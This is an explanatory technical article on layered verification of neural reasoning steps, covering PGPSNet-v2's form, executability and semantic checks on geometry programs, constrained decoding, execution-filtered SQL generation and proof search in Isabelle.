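# Layered verification of model-generated reasoning steps

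## Machine-readable reasoning steps and what verifying them means

Layered verification checks the step-by-step reasoning a neural network produces when it solves a problem. A separate program tests each step, starting with the tests that need the least computation, and discards a solution as soon as one of its steps fails. The tests compare a step with the grammar of the language it is written in, with what a computer can calculate from it, and with a stored set of rules. They don't require a known answer, so they work just as well on problems nobody has solved.

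The clearest statement of the design comes from PGPSNet-v2, a solver for school geometry problems that a group at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published in July 2024. It writes ten different solutions to a problem and passes them through a "theorem verifier" with three checks. The form check tests that a step's operator exists and that its operands fit the pattern the operator requires. The executability check tests that the executor, a program that carries out steps by computing or solving equations, can carry out the step. The semantic check tests that the operands satisfy the conditions under which the rule applies, for example that a triangle has a right angle before the solution applies the Pythagorean theorem to it. Among the solutions that pass every check on every step, the system returns the one to which the network assigned the highest confidence.

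### Several candidates, each with a confidence

A network of this kind does not deduce its solution. It writes it one symbol at a time, and at each position it gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. Multiplying those probabilities along a finished sequence y₁, y₂, …, yₘ gives the probability of the whole:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | problem) = P(y₁ | problem) × P(y₂ | y₁, problem) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, problem)

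This number serves as the confidence. It shrinks quickly as the solution gets longer. A solution of 14 symbols, each with a probability of 0.95, has a confidence of about 0.49.

At each position, beam search extends the ten most likely partial sequences by one symbol and keeps the ten most likely results. It ends with ten complete sequences ranked by confidence, each a candidate solution. If the network instead took only the most likely symbol each time, one early mistake would spoil everything after it.

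The confidence reflects what the network learned from worked examples, not a test of the geometry, and the ranking is often wrong. *A Multi-Modal Neural Geometric Solver with Textual Clauses Parsed from Diagram* (Zhang, Yin and Liu, 2023) described the first version of PGPSNet, which returned the first candidate that would execute and had no other safeguard. Its answer was right on 62.7% of test problems, but the top three candidates included a right answer on 79.5%. So on about one problem in six, the system returned a wrong answer even though the network had also generated a right one. A verifier might recover some of that gap without any change to the network.

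### Why a step needs an operator and operands

Geometry solvers write their solutions in three formats. *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning* (Cho, Qin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a triangle inscribed in a circle with an angle of 48° at A. In prose, the solver writes that arc BC is twice the angle that subtends it, so it is 96°. In a theorem sequence, the solver writes only "Inscribed Angle Theorem". In a program, it writes "Multiple N0 C2 V0", which multiplies the first number in the problem by the constant 2 and calls the result V0.

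The prose version is the easiest for a person to read but the hardest for a program to check, because something must first establish what the sentence claims. A common solution is to have a second language model grade the steps. Cho and colleagues object that these grades vary from run to run and that the grader's own factual knowledge may be unreliable. *SymStep* (2026), which checks logic puzzles, scheduling and financial reasoning as well as arithmetic, argues that a model verifier is not sound because it cannot guarantee that the steps it approves logically follow, whereas a symbolic check of each step gives the same verdict every time.

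A bare theorem name identifies the rule but leaves out the quantities, so a program has to search the figure for places where the theorem might apply and cannot check whether the solver had the right one in mind.

In the program line, "Multiple" is the operator, the name of the operation, and N0, C2 and V0 are its operands, the quantities to which the operation applies. A checker can look up the operator in a list, count the operands, substitute their values and compare them with the conditions of the rule, all without interpreting English.

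For reasoning that starts as prose, Cho and colleagues recommend translating the steps into a formal language and then checking each one with a symbolic engine. *VeryTrace* (2026) takes a similar approach outside geometry. A language model sorts each prose step into one of four types (assume, deduce, compute, conclude) and fills in a record for it. The record lists by number the earlier facts and steps that the claim depends on. A deduction must name its rule and the rule's arguments, and a computation must supply the expression to evaluate and the values it changes. These fields are equivalent to operators and operands, but here the translation can introduce errors before any check begins.

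### The step language of PGPSNet

PGPSNet avoids translation because its network generates programs directly. The language has 34 operators and 55 operands of four types: problem variables (N0, N1 and so on) stand for values given in the problem, process variables (V0, V1) for intermediate values, arguments for unknowns such as the x in "4x + 7", and constants (C2, C360) for fixed numbers.

Behind each operator stands a theorem entry, or "knowledge tuple" in the vocabulary of PGPSNet-v2. The entry for the Pythagorean theorem uses the theorem's Chinese name, Gougu:

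| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Operator | Gougu |
| Operands | a, b, c |
| Formula | a² + b² = c² |
| Semantic rules | a and b are the lengths of the two legs of a right triangle; c is the length of its hypotenuse |

Unlike most languages of its kind, PGPSNet's language treats each step as an equation between two expressions, as Cho and colleagues note. In many geometry programs, an operation takes numbers as input and returns a result. In PGPSNet's language, an unknown can stand in any position. Gougu with a process variable in third place yields the hypotenuse, and with one in first place it yields a leg. The executor, which Zhang and colleagues built on the algebra library SymPy, solves for the missing quantity, and later steps can then use the process variable's value.

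The solver's input is a diagram and a short text. Much of the information is only in the diagram, so the solver also uses textual clauses that describe it. For example, "line B C D" means that the three points lie on a line in that order, and "BD ⊥ EA on C" means that BD and EA meet at a right angle at C. One part of the network encodes the diagram, and another encodes the text and clauses. A decoder then writes the program.

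The decoder can use only the problem variables and arguments that occur in the problem, which rules out some errors before any checking. If a problem gives two numbers, no candidate can include N2. But the restriction applies to each symbol separately, so it does not ensure that the decoder puts three operands after Gougu, or picks the right three.

The network's training examples come from PGPS9K, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues assembled for the first PGPSNet. It has 9,022 problems of 30 types, on 4,000 diagrams. Of these, 2,891 problems come from an older collection, Geometry3K, and the rest from five textbooks for grades 6 to 12. More than 90% cannot be solved without the diagram. The solutions are short, with 2.43 operators on average, but two features of the problems make plausible mistakes easy. Several problems often share one diagram and differ by a few words, which can change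 the solution completely. Many of the given values are also irrelevant to the question, so a candidate can include a number that appears in the problem but does not belong in the step.

Each problem comes with one reference program, but a candidate can be correct without matching it. The legs of a right triangle are interchangeable, some steps can come in either order, and many problems can be solved in more than one way. The annotators fixed an order by convention and chose the most concise method. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that scores for matching the reference program often understate a solver's real performance. The theorem verifier tests a candidate against the rules of geometry, so a solution that the annotators never wrote down can still pass.

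### A worked problem

The example from here on is a geometry problem that Zhang and colleagues use to explain how they expand their training data by rewording problems. A is the centre of a circle through E, B and D. The chord BD crosses the radius EA at right angles at the point C, and a line joins A to D. The given lengths are CA = 3 and EC = 2, which become N0 and N1. The task is to find the length of BD.

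A correct program has four lines:

| Step | Equation | Value | Meaning in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum N0 N1 V0 | 3 + 2 = V0 | V0 = 5 | the radius EA |
| Gougu N0 V1 V0 | 3² + V1² = 5² | V1 = 4 | CD, half of the chord |
| Multiple V1 C2 V2 | 4 × 2 = V2 | V2 = 8 | the whole chord BD |
| Get V2 | | 8 | the answer |

The program is complete as a calculation, but it has gaps as a proof. V0 is first the length of EA, and in the next line it is the length of AD, the hypotenuse of triangle ACD. This is valid because EA and AD are both radii, but no step records that reason. The doubling in the third line likewise depends on a theorem that the program does not name, that a radius perpendicular to a chord bisects the chord. Each step passes on only a number, with no record of which segment it measures. To confirm that Gougu has received the sides of an actual right triangle, a checker has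 to get the missing facts from somewhere other than the program.

### Why passing is not proof

Each of the three checks tests a necessary condition. A correct step must be well formed, the executor must be able to carry it out, and it must respect the conditions of its rule. A step that fails any check is therefore wrong, provided that the check itself is sound. Passing all three does not guarantee that a step is correct.

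The numbering in the worked problem shows that a line can pass both the form and executability checks and still be wrong. N0 is the first value to appear in the clauses. Some of the rewordings that Zhang and colleagues generate shuffle the clauses, and if EC = 2 comes first, then N0 is 2 and N1 is 3. The correct second line is now "Gougu N1 V1 V0". If a network still writes "Gougu N0 V1 V0", the line is well formed and easy to solve, but it gives V1 = √21 and a chord of about 9.17. Only a check that can establish that EC is not a side of triangle ACD will detect the mistake.

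A false acceptance is a wrong step or solution that passes the checks, and some false acceptances still produce the right number. For example, on the original numbering, the program "Sum N0 N1 V0, Sum N0 V0 V1, Get V1" adds 3 and 2 to get 5, then 3 and 5 to get 8, which happens to be the length of BD. Each sum is also true of the figure, since 8 is the distance from C through the centre to the far side of the circle, but the steps do not justify 8 as the length of the chord. The program would still count as a success under completion accuracy, which is the share of problems on which the system's own final answer is right with no answer options to choose from. Whether a verifier rejects the program depends on whether any check compares the final quantity with the one the problem asks for.

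Other false acceptances arise before the first step, because a check on the steps cannot detect an error in the description of the figure it checks them against. Suppose the system misreads the label on CA as 8 instead of 3. The correct program then gives a radius of 10, a half-chord of 6 and an answer of 12, and every step is valid for the figure as the system recorded it. Zhang and colleagues removed this source of error from their 2023 experiments by using clauses from human annotation of the diagrams. Cho and colleagues report that geometry solvers frequently misperceive the points and lines in a diagram, especially when they write in prose.

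The opposite error, a false rejection, occurs when a correct step or solution fails a check. This could not happen if every condition were necessary, so each false rejection means that a check is too strict or that the knowledge base is missing a rule. For example, "Gougu V1 N0 V0" states the same equation as the second line of the worked program with the legs exchanged, and a form check that required the annotators' order would reject it. A candidate might also solve the problem with the intersecting chords theorem. C divides the diameter through E into pieces of 2 and 8, whose product is 16, so half of the chord is 4. This solution is correct, but it would fail the form check in any system whose list of operators did not include the theorem.

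A candidate must pass every check, so adding a check can only remove candidates. This may reduce false acceptances, but it cannot reduce false rejections and may increase them. A strict verifier is therefore useful only if the wrong candidates it removes outnumber or outrank the correct ones it removes.

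## The form check

The form check requires the least computation of the three and needs no arithmetic. *Fuse, Reason and Verify* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024), which introduced PGPSNet-v2, describes it as searching the knowledge base for the step's operator, then comparing the operands with the theorem entry.

### Looking up the operator and counting the operands

The verifier receives a program as one sequence without brackets. For the chord problem, the sequence is "Sum N0 N1 V0 Gougu N0 V1 V0 Multiple V1 C2 V2 Get V2". Each operator starts a new step, so the verifier can split the sequence at the operators. If the knowledge base has no entry for an operator, the verifier rejects the program.

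PGPSNet-v2 can write only the 34 operators in its vocabulary, so this should rarely happen. A general language model has no such limit and can invent a plausible theorem name. The look-up also depends on consistent naming. The paper's list of theorems calls the angle sum of a polygon "Ngon_Ang", while its list of program symbols calls it "Ngon_Angsum". This is probably a slip in the paper, but the same mismatch in the software would make the check reject every correct use of the theorem.

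The next test counts the operands. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Geo_Mean N0 N1". In the geometric mean theorem, the altitude to the hypotenuse of a right triangle cuts the hypotenuse into two pieces whose product equals the square of the altitude. The entry's formula is a × b = c², which has three operands. The step has only two, so its equation has nothing on the right-hand side. "Gougu N0 V1" in the chord problem has the same defect, because it gives two sides of a triangle where the Pythagorean theorem needs three. The check rejects it without working out which side is missing.

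Some operators accept varying numbers of operands, which makes omissions harder to catch. The circumference operator takes two operands for a full circle and three for an arc, while Sum and Multiple take any number, with the last as the result. If the network leaves out the word "Gougu" in the chord program, the program begins "Sum N0 N1 V0 N0 V1 V0", which is a well-formed sum of five terms. V0 cancels, leaving V1 = −8, so a later check has to detect the negative length.

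The published check compares the number of operands but not their order, so it accepts "Gougu V1 N0 V0", which is the correct step with its legs exchanged. Zhang and colleagues' convention puts process variables before problem variables when operands are exchangeable. Enforcing that order would reject their own program for the chord problem, which puts N0, a problem variable, before V1, a process variable.

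### Types, definitions and duplicates

Richer form checks also test each operand's type. In PGPSNet, N0 is only a number. The cosine operator takes two sides and an angle, but "Gcos N0 N1 N2" has the right form whether N2 is an angle of 40° or a length of 40. A checker could give every variable a type by using the clauses that describe the diagram, where lengths appear as "CA = 3" and angles as "m ∠CBF = 40.1".

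*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a typed language for competition geometry called GeoIR. A language model writes the problem in GeoIR, and a fixed set of rules translates the result into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Before the translation, a program checks for undeclared objects, wrong numbers of operands, type mismatches and malformed structures. The parser in *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also rejects duplicate declarations.

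The test for undeclared objects is a scope check, which lets a step use a name only if it is already defined. *VeryTrace* applies the same rule to references between steps, so each step may refer only to earlier ones. The rule has to be changed for PGPSNet, where a process variable can first appear as the unknown. For example, V1 is undefined before "Gougu N0 V1 V0", which solves for it. "Gougu V1 V2 V0" introduces two unknowns but is still well formed, and only the executor can determine whether it has a solution.

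Reusing a variable name also has a different effect in PGPSNet's language. If the third line of the chord program were "Multiple V1 C2 V0", a language with declarations would produce an error because V0 already exists. In PGPSNet's language, the line means that 4 × 2 = 5.

How often steps fail on form depends heavily on the language. Shen and colleagues report that when seven language models wrote Lean in a single attempt, 36.6% of their statements passed Lean's parser and type checker. When the models instead wrote in GeoIR, a small language that leaves fewer ways to go wrong, the average pass rate was 83.1% with no rounds of repair.

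There is also some evidence that such tests are worth running. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) applies deterministic tests before a compute-intensive verifier for competition mathematics. The tests reject a step that a program cannot parse, that uses an undefined symbol, that applies an operator to the wrong kind of expression, or that contradicts a known constraint. With a small model of one billion parameters, they cut verifier calls from 64 to 58 per problem and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.6%. The test for contradictions checks more than form, so the form checks account for only part of these gains.

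### The self-limited decoder

Checking form after generation wastes candidates. If three of the ten sequences from beam search lack an operand, the verifier has only seven left to choose from. The alternative is to prevent the network from writing malformed steps.

PGPSNet-v2 does part of this by restricting its decoder to the problem variables and arguments that occur in the problem, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the decoder self-limited. For the chord problem, the restriction reduces the choice at each position from 89 symbols to 54. But all 34 operators remain available after "Gougu N0 V1", so the form check is still needed.

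Zhang and colleagues tested the self-limited decoder on Geometry3K, in a version of the solver without language-model pre-training or attention to the diagram. Adding the decoder raised the share of problems the solver answered correctly from 30.0% to 40.6%, and the share of programs that matched the reference from 27.1% to 38.6%.

Not all of that gain comes from better form, because the decoder also changes its input embeddings, the vectors that represent symbols inside the network:

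e(s) = a learned vector for the symbol s, if s is an operator, process variable or constant

e(s) = the encoder's vector at the place where s occurs in the problem text, if s is a problem variable or argument

In an ordinary decoder, N0 would have the same vector in every problem. Here the vector comes from N0's context in the problem, so it can encode that N0 is the length of CA. That may help the network choose the right number among several that would all be well formed. Zhang and colleagues credit both changes but report no test of either alone. Pre-training by itself raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.2%, and they did not repeat the comparison with pre-training in place, so it is also unclear how much the decoder adds to the finished system.

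### Grammar-constrained decoding

A more general method enforces a complete grammar, the set of rules that defines which sequences of symbols are valid. The method comes from work on generating code and database queries. According to *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023), Yin and Neubig had a network build a program's syntax tree in 2017 instead of writing its symbols one after another. In *PICARD*, Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) left the network unchanged and added a separate parser that rejects invalid symbols as the network writes a query in SQL, the standard database language.

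*N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) shows how this works within beam search. To save time, the parser tests only the few most probable next symbols. It drops one candidate for a grammar error (the empty expression "count") and another for a scope error (naming a table, "vocal", that the database does not contain).

In its usual form, the method repeats the same operations at every position. A parser reads what the network has written so far and determines which symbols may come next. A mask sets the probability of every other symbol to zero. The program then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again:

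P′(s) = P(s) / Z if the grammar allows s, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that after "Gougu N0 V1" the network gives a probability of 0.5 to "Multiple", 0.3 to V0, 0.1 to N1 and 0.1 to all other operands together. Gougu needs a third operand, so the mask removes "Multiple". Z is then 0.5, which raises the probability of V0 to 0.6 and that of N1 to 0.2.

The step will now be well formed, but it may still be wrong. One time in five the network would write "Gougu N0 V1 N1", which means 3² + V1² = 2² and has no real solution. In that case, the mask replaces an error that the form check would catch with one that it can't.

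The mask can also favour bad beginnings. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call it myopic because it blocks only the symbols that would break the grammar immediately. If the network often starts a program in a way that it would almost never complete validly, the mask leaves that beginning as common as before and forces a valid ending onto it. A method that weighed whole programs would make that beginning rare. Exact correction is intractable, so methods can only approximate it.

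### Whether the constraint harms reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves the harm for grammars that allow only a final answer, such as a single 0 or 1, and so prevent the model from writing intermediate steps. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, a network with a fixed number of layers then cannot decide in general whether a path leads from one point of a directed graph to another, although it can if it may write out its steps. *CRANE* extends the grammar to allow free reasoning before the constrained answer, which improved accuracy on mathematics and logic problems by up to 10 percentage points over the alternatives. The proof has less bearing on PGPSNet's language, which already has room for intermediate results.

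When a model has room to reason, most of the accuracy loss seems to come from the request for a format rather than the mask. Lee and colleagues asked six open-weight models for solutions in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without a mask. The request alone reduced accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask reduced it by a further 1.6. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy did not improve. Most of the loss disappeared when the models first reasoned in ordinary text and then reformatted the result.

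Three newer closed models lost little or nothing from the format request, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar allowed.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach a more favourable conclusion from open models of up to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompt and the same expected format, a mask matched or improved accuracy. On a task that consists of joining the last letters of several names, for instance, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 86.8% to 89.9%. They also give a mathematical reason. If Y is the right answer and the grammar allows it, then

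P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ) ≥ P(Y)

because no Z is greater than 1. The mask therefore can't make the right answer less probable. But the same inequality holds for every wrong answer that is well formed.

The two results differ partly because of scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so the mask gets credit for making answers readable. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from a malformed output. The stricter scoring is more relevant to a step verifier, since an executor can't run a malformed program. Lee and colleagues caution against extending their findings to grammars that encode correctness requirements.

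PGPSNet-v2 also learns to write only programs, so it has no free-form reasoning that a format constraint could disrupt. A mask that enforced operand counts would probably hurt its performance very little, although Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the larger and more consistent gains came from constraints that use facts about the task, such as requiring exactly four letters when the problem has four names. These gains reached 17.4%, though mostly on the last-letter task. The self-limited decoder similarly takes its list of permitted variables from the problem.

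### Well formed and false

"Gougu N1 N0 V0" passes every test of form because it has a known operator and three operands, and both given numbers occur in the problem. As the first line of the chord program, it would give V0 = √13, or about 3.61, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs EC and CA. No such triangle exists, because EC and CA lie on the same radius. As the second line, after V0 has taken the value 5, it would give the false equation 4 + 9 = 25. The form check accepts the line in both places because it doesn't use the values or the figure.

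Banerjee and colleagues show the same thing in a word problem about hiring a vehicle with some free hours. Under a mask, the model wrote a valid formula that charged the customer for those hours.

Shen and colleagues' experiment suggests how common such errors can be, even with strict type checking. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 200 geometry statements through GeoIR, and Lean's parser and type checker accepted all of them. Three experts, voting by majority, judged only 157 to be faithful to the original problems. An automated prover then found counterexamples to 22 of those 157, which leaves at most 135 correct statements. The formal version of one problem, from the 2007 International Mathematical Olympiad, omitted the condition that the corners of a parallelogram cannot all lie on one line. The conclusion is false for a flattened parallelogram, but the types were correct because its corners are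 still four points.

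## The executability check

Once a step passes the form check, the executor substitutes the known values into the theorem's formula and tries to solve for any unknowns. If it can't get a result, the verifier rejects the candidate. In PGPSNet-v2, adding this check to the form check raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on model size.

### From a step to a number

The executor keeps a record of every known value. For the chord problem, the record starts with N0 = 3 and N1 = 2. To run "Sum N0 N1 V0", the executor takes the formula a + b = c from the theorem entry and substitutes the operands to get 3 + 2 = V0. SymPy solves the equation, and the executor stores V0 = 5 for the next line.

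Zhang and colleagues designed the executor to solve for one or several unknowns at once. When a step cannot proceed, the executor returns a message explaining why. It also has a time limit, mainly for nonlinear equations, so that one hard step does not hold up the whole system.

The executor handles letters in the problem, such as x, the same way. One problem in PGPS9K shows three lines crossing at a point and gives two opposite angles as 4x + 7 and 71 degrees. The program "Equal N0 N1 Get x" sets these angles equal. The executor solves 4x + 7 = 71 and stores x = 16, and "Get x" then retrieves that value.

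Even a step that only looks up a value can fail the executability check. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the check with a problem about secants, lines that cut a circle twice, in which a correct solution finds x and then uses it to find y. The third step of one candidate solution is "Get x", but its first two steps have not determined x. The third step passes the form check because it has a known operator, the right number of operands and a letter that occurs in the problem. The executor has no value to return for x, so the candidate fails the executability check.

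### Too few equations

The chord program fails in the same way if the network leaves out its first line. It then begins with "Gougu N0 V1 V0", which means

3² + V1² = V0²

This is one equation with two unknowns. V1 = 4 and V0 = 5 satisfy it, but so do V1 = 1 and V0 = √10, as do the sides of any other right triangle with a leg of 3. The next line, "Multiple V1 C2 V2", adds a second equation but also a third unknown, so V2 still has no single value when the program reaches "Get V2".

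The line that fails is correct. The mistake is the missing sum, so a failed step does not always show where a solution went wrong.

An executor could reject this program at the first line, on the rule that each step must determine its unknowns immediately. Or it could store the equation, wait for more, and reject the program only at "Get V2". The verdict is the same here, but the stricter rule would reject some correct programs. Suppose a right triangle has a hypotenuse of 10 and an altitude of 4 to the hypotenuse, and the task is to find the two pieces into which the altitude cuts it. With N0 = 10 and N1 = 4, a program could begin "Sum V0 V1 N0 Geo_Mean V0 V1 N1":

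V0 + V1 = 10

V0 × V1 = 4²

Neither equation has a unique solution, but together they give pieces of 2 and 8. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which rule their executor follows. Since it can solve for several unknowns at once, it probably allows for cases like this one.

Algebra alone also cannot determine which variable has which value in the example, since V0 can be 2 and V1 can be 8, or the other way round. If the task is to find the longer piece, the executor needs information from the figure to choose between the two solutions.

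### Impossible equations and unwanted roots

With V0 = 5 already stored, the second line of the chord program can go wrong in several ways, and the executor detects only some of them:

| Second line | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gougu N0 V1 V0 (correct) | 9 + V1² = 25 | V1 = 4 or −4 |
| Gougu V0 V1 N0 | 25 + V1² = 9 | V1 = 4i or −4i |
| Gougu N1 N0 V0 | 4 + 9 = 25 | none |
| Gougu N1 V1 V0 | 4 + V1² = 25 | V1 = √21 or −√21 |

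"Gougu V0 V1 N0" swaps a leg with the hypotenuse, so V1² must equal −16. This equation has complex solutions, such as 4i, but no real ones. SymPy treats an unknown as complex unless the programmer declares it real or positive. If the programmer has declared V1 real, the equation has no solution and the program fails the executability check. Otherwise the executor stores 4i, continues, and reports a chord of length 8i.

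The semantic check can still reject the line, because the theorem entry requires each leg to be shorter than the hypotenuse, and 5 is not less than 3. The verdict is therefore the same either way, but the rejection comes from a different check.

Zhang and colleagues don't describe how their executor treats complex roots, but it seems to accept negative values. In another candidate for the secant problem, a wrong length in the first step led to a negative value in the second, and the semantic rules, rather than the executor, rejected it. The gain they measure for each check depends partly on settings like these.

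Unwanted roots can also spoil a correct step. The correct second line has the solutions 4 and −4, and if the executor kept −4, it would report a chord of −8. Declaring every unknown positive would prevent this. That is safe for lengths, but it would cause false rejections for some other unknowns. For example, if an angle of 4x + 79 degrees equals 71 degrees, x is −2.

"Gougu N1 N0 V0" has no unknown to solve for, so the executor can only test whether the equation is true. An executor that does this will reject the line. "Gougu N1 V1 V0" is more dangerous because it runs without error. It gives the same wrong chord as the misnumbered program, about 9.17, and only the semantic check can catch it.

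### Why a timeout can reject a correct step

A time limit keeps the verifier usable, but running out of time is not evidence of a mistake. PGPSNet's knowledge base includes a formula for the area of a circular segment, the region between a chord and its arc. For a radius a, an angle of b degrees at the centre and an area c, the formula is

π × a² × b / 360 − a² × sin(b) / 2 = c

Finding the area from the radius and the angle is simple arithmetic. Finding the angle b from the area is much harder for a program that manipulates symbols, because b occurs both on its own and inside a sine, and algebra can't isolate it. With a radius of 10 and an area of 28.54, the solver might search until the time limit expires, and a valid step would fail only because of the choice of solver. A numerical method that repeatedly halves the range of possible angles would quickly find that b is about 90 degrees.

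A time limit also makes the verdict depend on the speed of the computer and on what else it is running, so a symbolic check may no longer be repeatable.

Evidence from database queries suggests that timeouts often have a harmless cause. *SIRIUS-SQL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns questions into queries and runs each one for up to 120 seconds. When a query times out, the system treats it as possibly right but inefficient, and a language model rewrites it to run faster without changing its meaning. In tests with three pairs of models, the system resolved 86% to 94% of timeouts, meaning that the final queries ran and returned something, though they were not necessarily right. A verifier that treated every timeout as an error would have rejected all the queries that timed out.

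### Running database queries

Text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, has the longest record of using execution as a filter. *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding* (Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues, 2018) introduced running a query while the network is still generating it. The queries in the paper's main test select a column from one table, sometimes count or add up its entries, and restrict the rows with conditions. The decoder runs the query once the network has chosen the column, and again after each condition. It drops a partial query from the beam if the query causes an error or returns no rows.

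In one example, the condition "opponent > Haugar" causes an error because it applies a numerical comparison to a name. The condition "opponent = UEFA" runs, but no row matches it. Another question asks how long the actress Joyce Jacobs played her character. The network first searched for her name in the column of characters and got an empty result. With the filter, it searched the column of actors instead.

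Dropping queries that return no results assumes that every question has an answer in the database. That is often reasonable, but a search for flights on a day with no flights should return nothing, and this filter would reject the correct query.

For the best model in the test, the filter reduced the share of queries with execution errors from 10.7% to 0.01%. Accuracy rose only about half as much, from 78.4% to 83.8%. In roughly half of the cases where the filter removed a faulty query, the replacement ran but was still wrong.

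Most of the improvement came from checking conditions as the network generated them. Without those checks, accuracy was 80.2%. The method helped less on a set of air travel questions, where the queries combine six tables on average. Wang and colleagues could filter only finished queries on this set. Errors fell from 10.5% to 6.3%, but accuracy rose by just 0.9 points.

Partial execution requires the unfinished text to be a valid query. In standard SQL it often isn't, but in PipeSQL, a newer dialect, a query is a sequence of operations that can be run after each one is added. In *Query and Conquer*, Borchmann and Wydmuch (2025) had models write several versions of the next operation, ran them all, and continued from the one whose output was most similar to the others.

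Applying the method to partial queries instead of ten finished ones raised Llama 8B from 14.8% to 22.8% but lowered Llama 70B from 51.2% to 48.7%. One reason for the drop is that two correct queries can start differently. For example, two queries that combine a table of employees with a table of departments can begin with different tables, so their outputs differ after the first link but agree after the second. Borchmann and Wydmuch therefore added a "patience" setting that drops a partial query only after it has lost three comparisons. With this setting, Llama 8B reached 24.7% and Llama 70B 52.0%, and all ten models did better than with finished queries alone.

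Switching from ordinary SQL to the dialect reduced accuracy by 5 to 20 points, because models know the dialect less well. PGPSNet's language needs no such dialect, since the executor could run each line as soon as the network completed it. But PGPSNet-v2 verifies only finished programs.

Newer models make far fewer of the mistakes that execution can detect. Luo and colleagues generated up to 32 queries for each of 1,534 questions. Their system normally screens out queries with faulty syntax or non-existent columns before running them. When they turned this screening off, only 92 queries caused runtime errors. Between 1,021 and 1,178 queries, depending on the models, ran but returned nothing.

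Few queries fail, so removing them improves accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was 74.3% without screening or repair, 74.8% when the system screened queries and dropped those that failed, and 75.0% when it also tried to repair the failures. All three versions chose the final query by a majority vote over the results.

The remaining errors show that a query can run without error and still be wrong. In the best of these versions, a correct query was available but lost the vote on 7.2% of the questions. On another 17.7%, no query in the pool was correct, although every query that reached the vote had run and returned rows. A database engine can confirm that a column exists and that a comparison suits its type, but it has no access to the question. If the table had included a character named Joyce Jacobs, the mistaken query would have returned a number of years and passed the check.

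Borchmann and Wydmuch similarly found that most of their method's improvement came from replacing queries that ran but were wrong, not queries that failed to run. Comparing the results of several queries helped more than testing whether each one ran.

### Running a step in a proof assistant

In a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, running a step also checks its logic. The program keeps a list of the goals left to prove and the facts available for proving them. Each command changes that list. If a command applies a theorem, the theorem's conditions become new goals unless the program can prove them immediately.

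The main difference between PGPSNet's executor and a proof assistant is that the executor does not check whether a theorem applies. SymPy receives only a² + b² = c² and solves it for any three quantities. To apply the Pythagorean theorem to triangle ACD, a proof assistant would also require a proof that the angle at C is a right angle and a reason for using the length of EA as that of AD. The chord program records neither, so a proof assistant would not accept it as it stands.

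*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of execution to guide a search for proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel verified with the proof assistant Isabelle. At each point in a proof, a language model suggests about twelve continuations of one or two commands each. A fast filter, much like a form check, removes duplicates, malformed commands and references to unavailable theorems. PROMISE then runs the remaining continuations in Isabelle, with a limit of 120 seconds for each.

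A run can have three outcomes:

- The command fails. PROMISE drops it and includes a summary of the error in later prompts.
- The command works but leaves goals to prove. The new state becomes a candidate for further search, and PROMISE keeps the most promising states, mainly those with the fewest goals left.
- The command leaves no goals. PROMISE then reconstructs the whole proof and accepts it only if Isabelle can build the complete theory, the file of definitions and proofs that contains the theorem.

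The final build catches proofs that appear complete during the search but fail in their full setting. Every success in the evaluation is therefore a proof that Isabelle can replay from start to finish.

Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 223 theorems, with 100 at level P1, 100 at the harder level P2 and 23 at level P3. They compared it with their own versions of two earlier systems. Selene writes a complete proof in each attempt, while Rango builds a proof step by step. The numbers of theorems proved were:

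| Language model and level | Selene, five attempts | Rango | PROMISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, P1 | 30 | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, P2 | 2 | 21 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, P3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, P1 | 42 | 35 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, P2 | 14 | 14 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1, P1 | 54 | 47 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1, P2 | 23 | 35 | 33 |

PROMISE proved the most theorems in every setting except GPT-4.1 on P2, where Rango proved two more. Ahn and colleagues suspect that their detailed prompt restricted GPT-4.1 too much, which would also help explain why GPT-4.1 did worse with PROMISE than the older GPT-3.5-turbo did. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the totals are a better guide to the differences between the methods than to what current models can prove.

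Running steps one at a time probably accounts for some of PROMISE's advantage over Selene. When Selene had 30 attempts instead of five, its P1 total with the Qwen model rose from 30 to 40, while PROMISE proved 77 with about 30 calls to the model per theorem. But PROMISE also gives the model fragments of earlier proofs that went through similar states, and no experiment separates the two effects. Rango runs its steps in Isabelle too, so execution alone can't explain why PROMISE usually beat it.

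Time limits also complicated the comparison. Rango normally searches for a fixed time, but communication with Isabelle was so slow that some searches ended before Rango had tried enough steps. Ahn and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of 24 steps per attempt, which made the results less dependent on connection speed.

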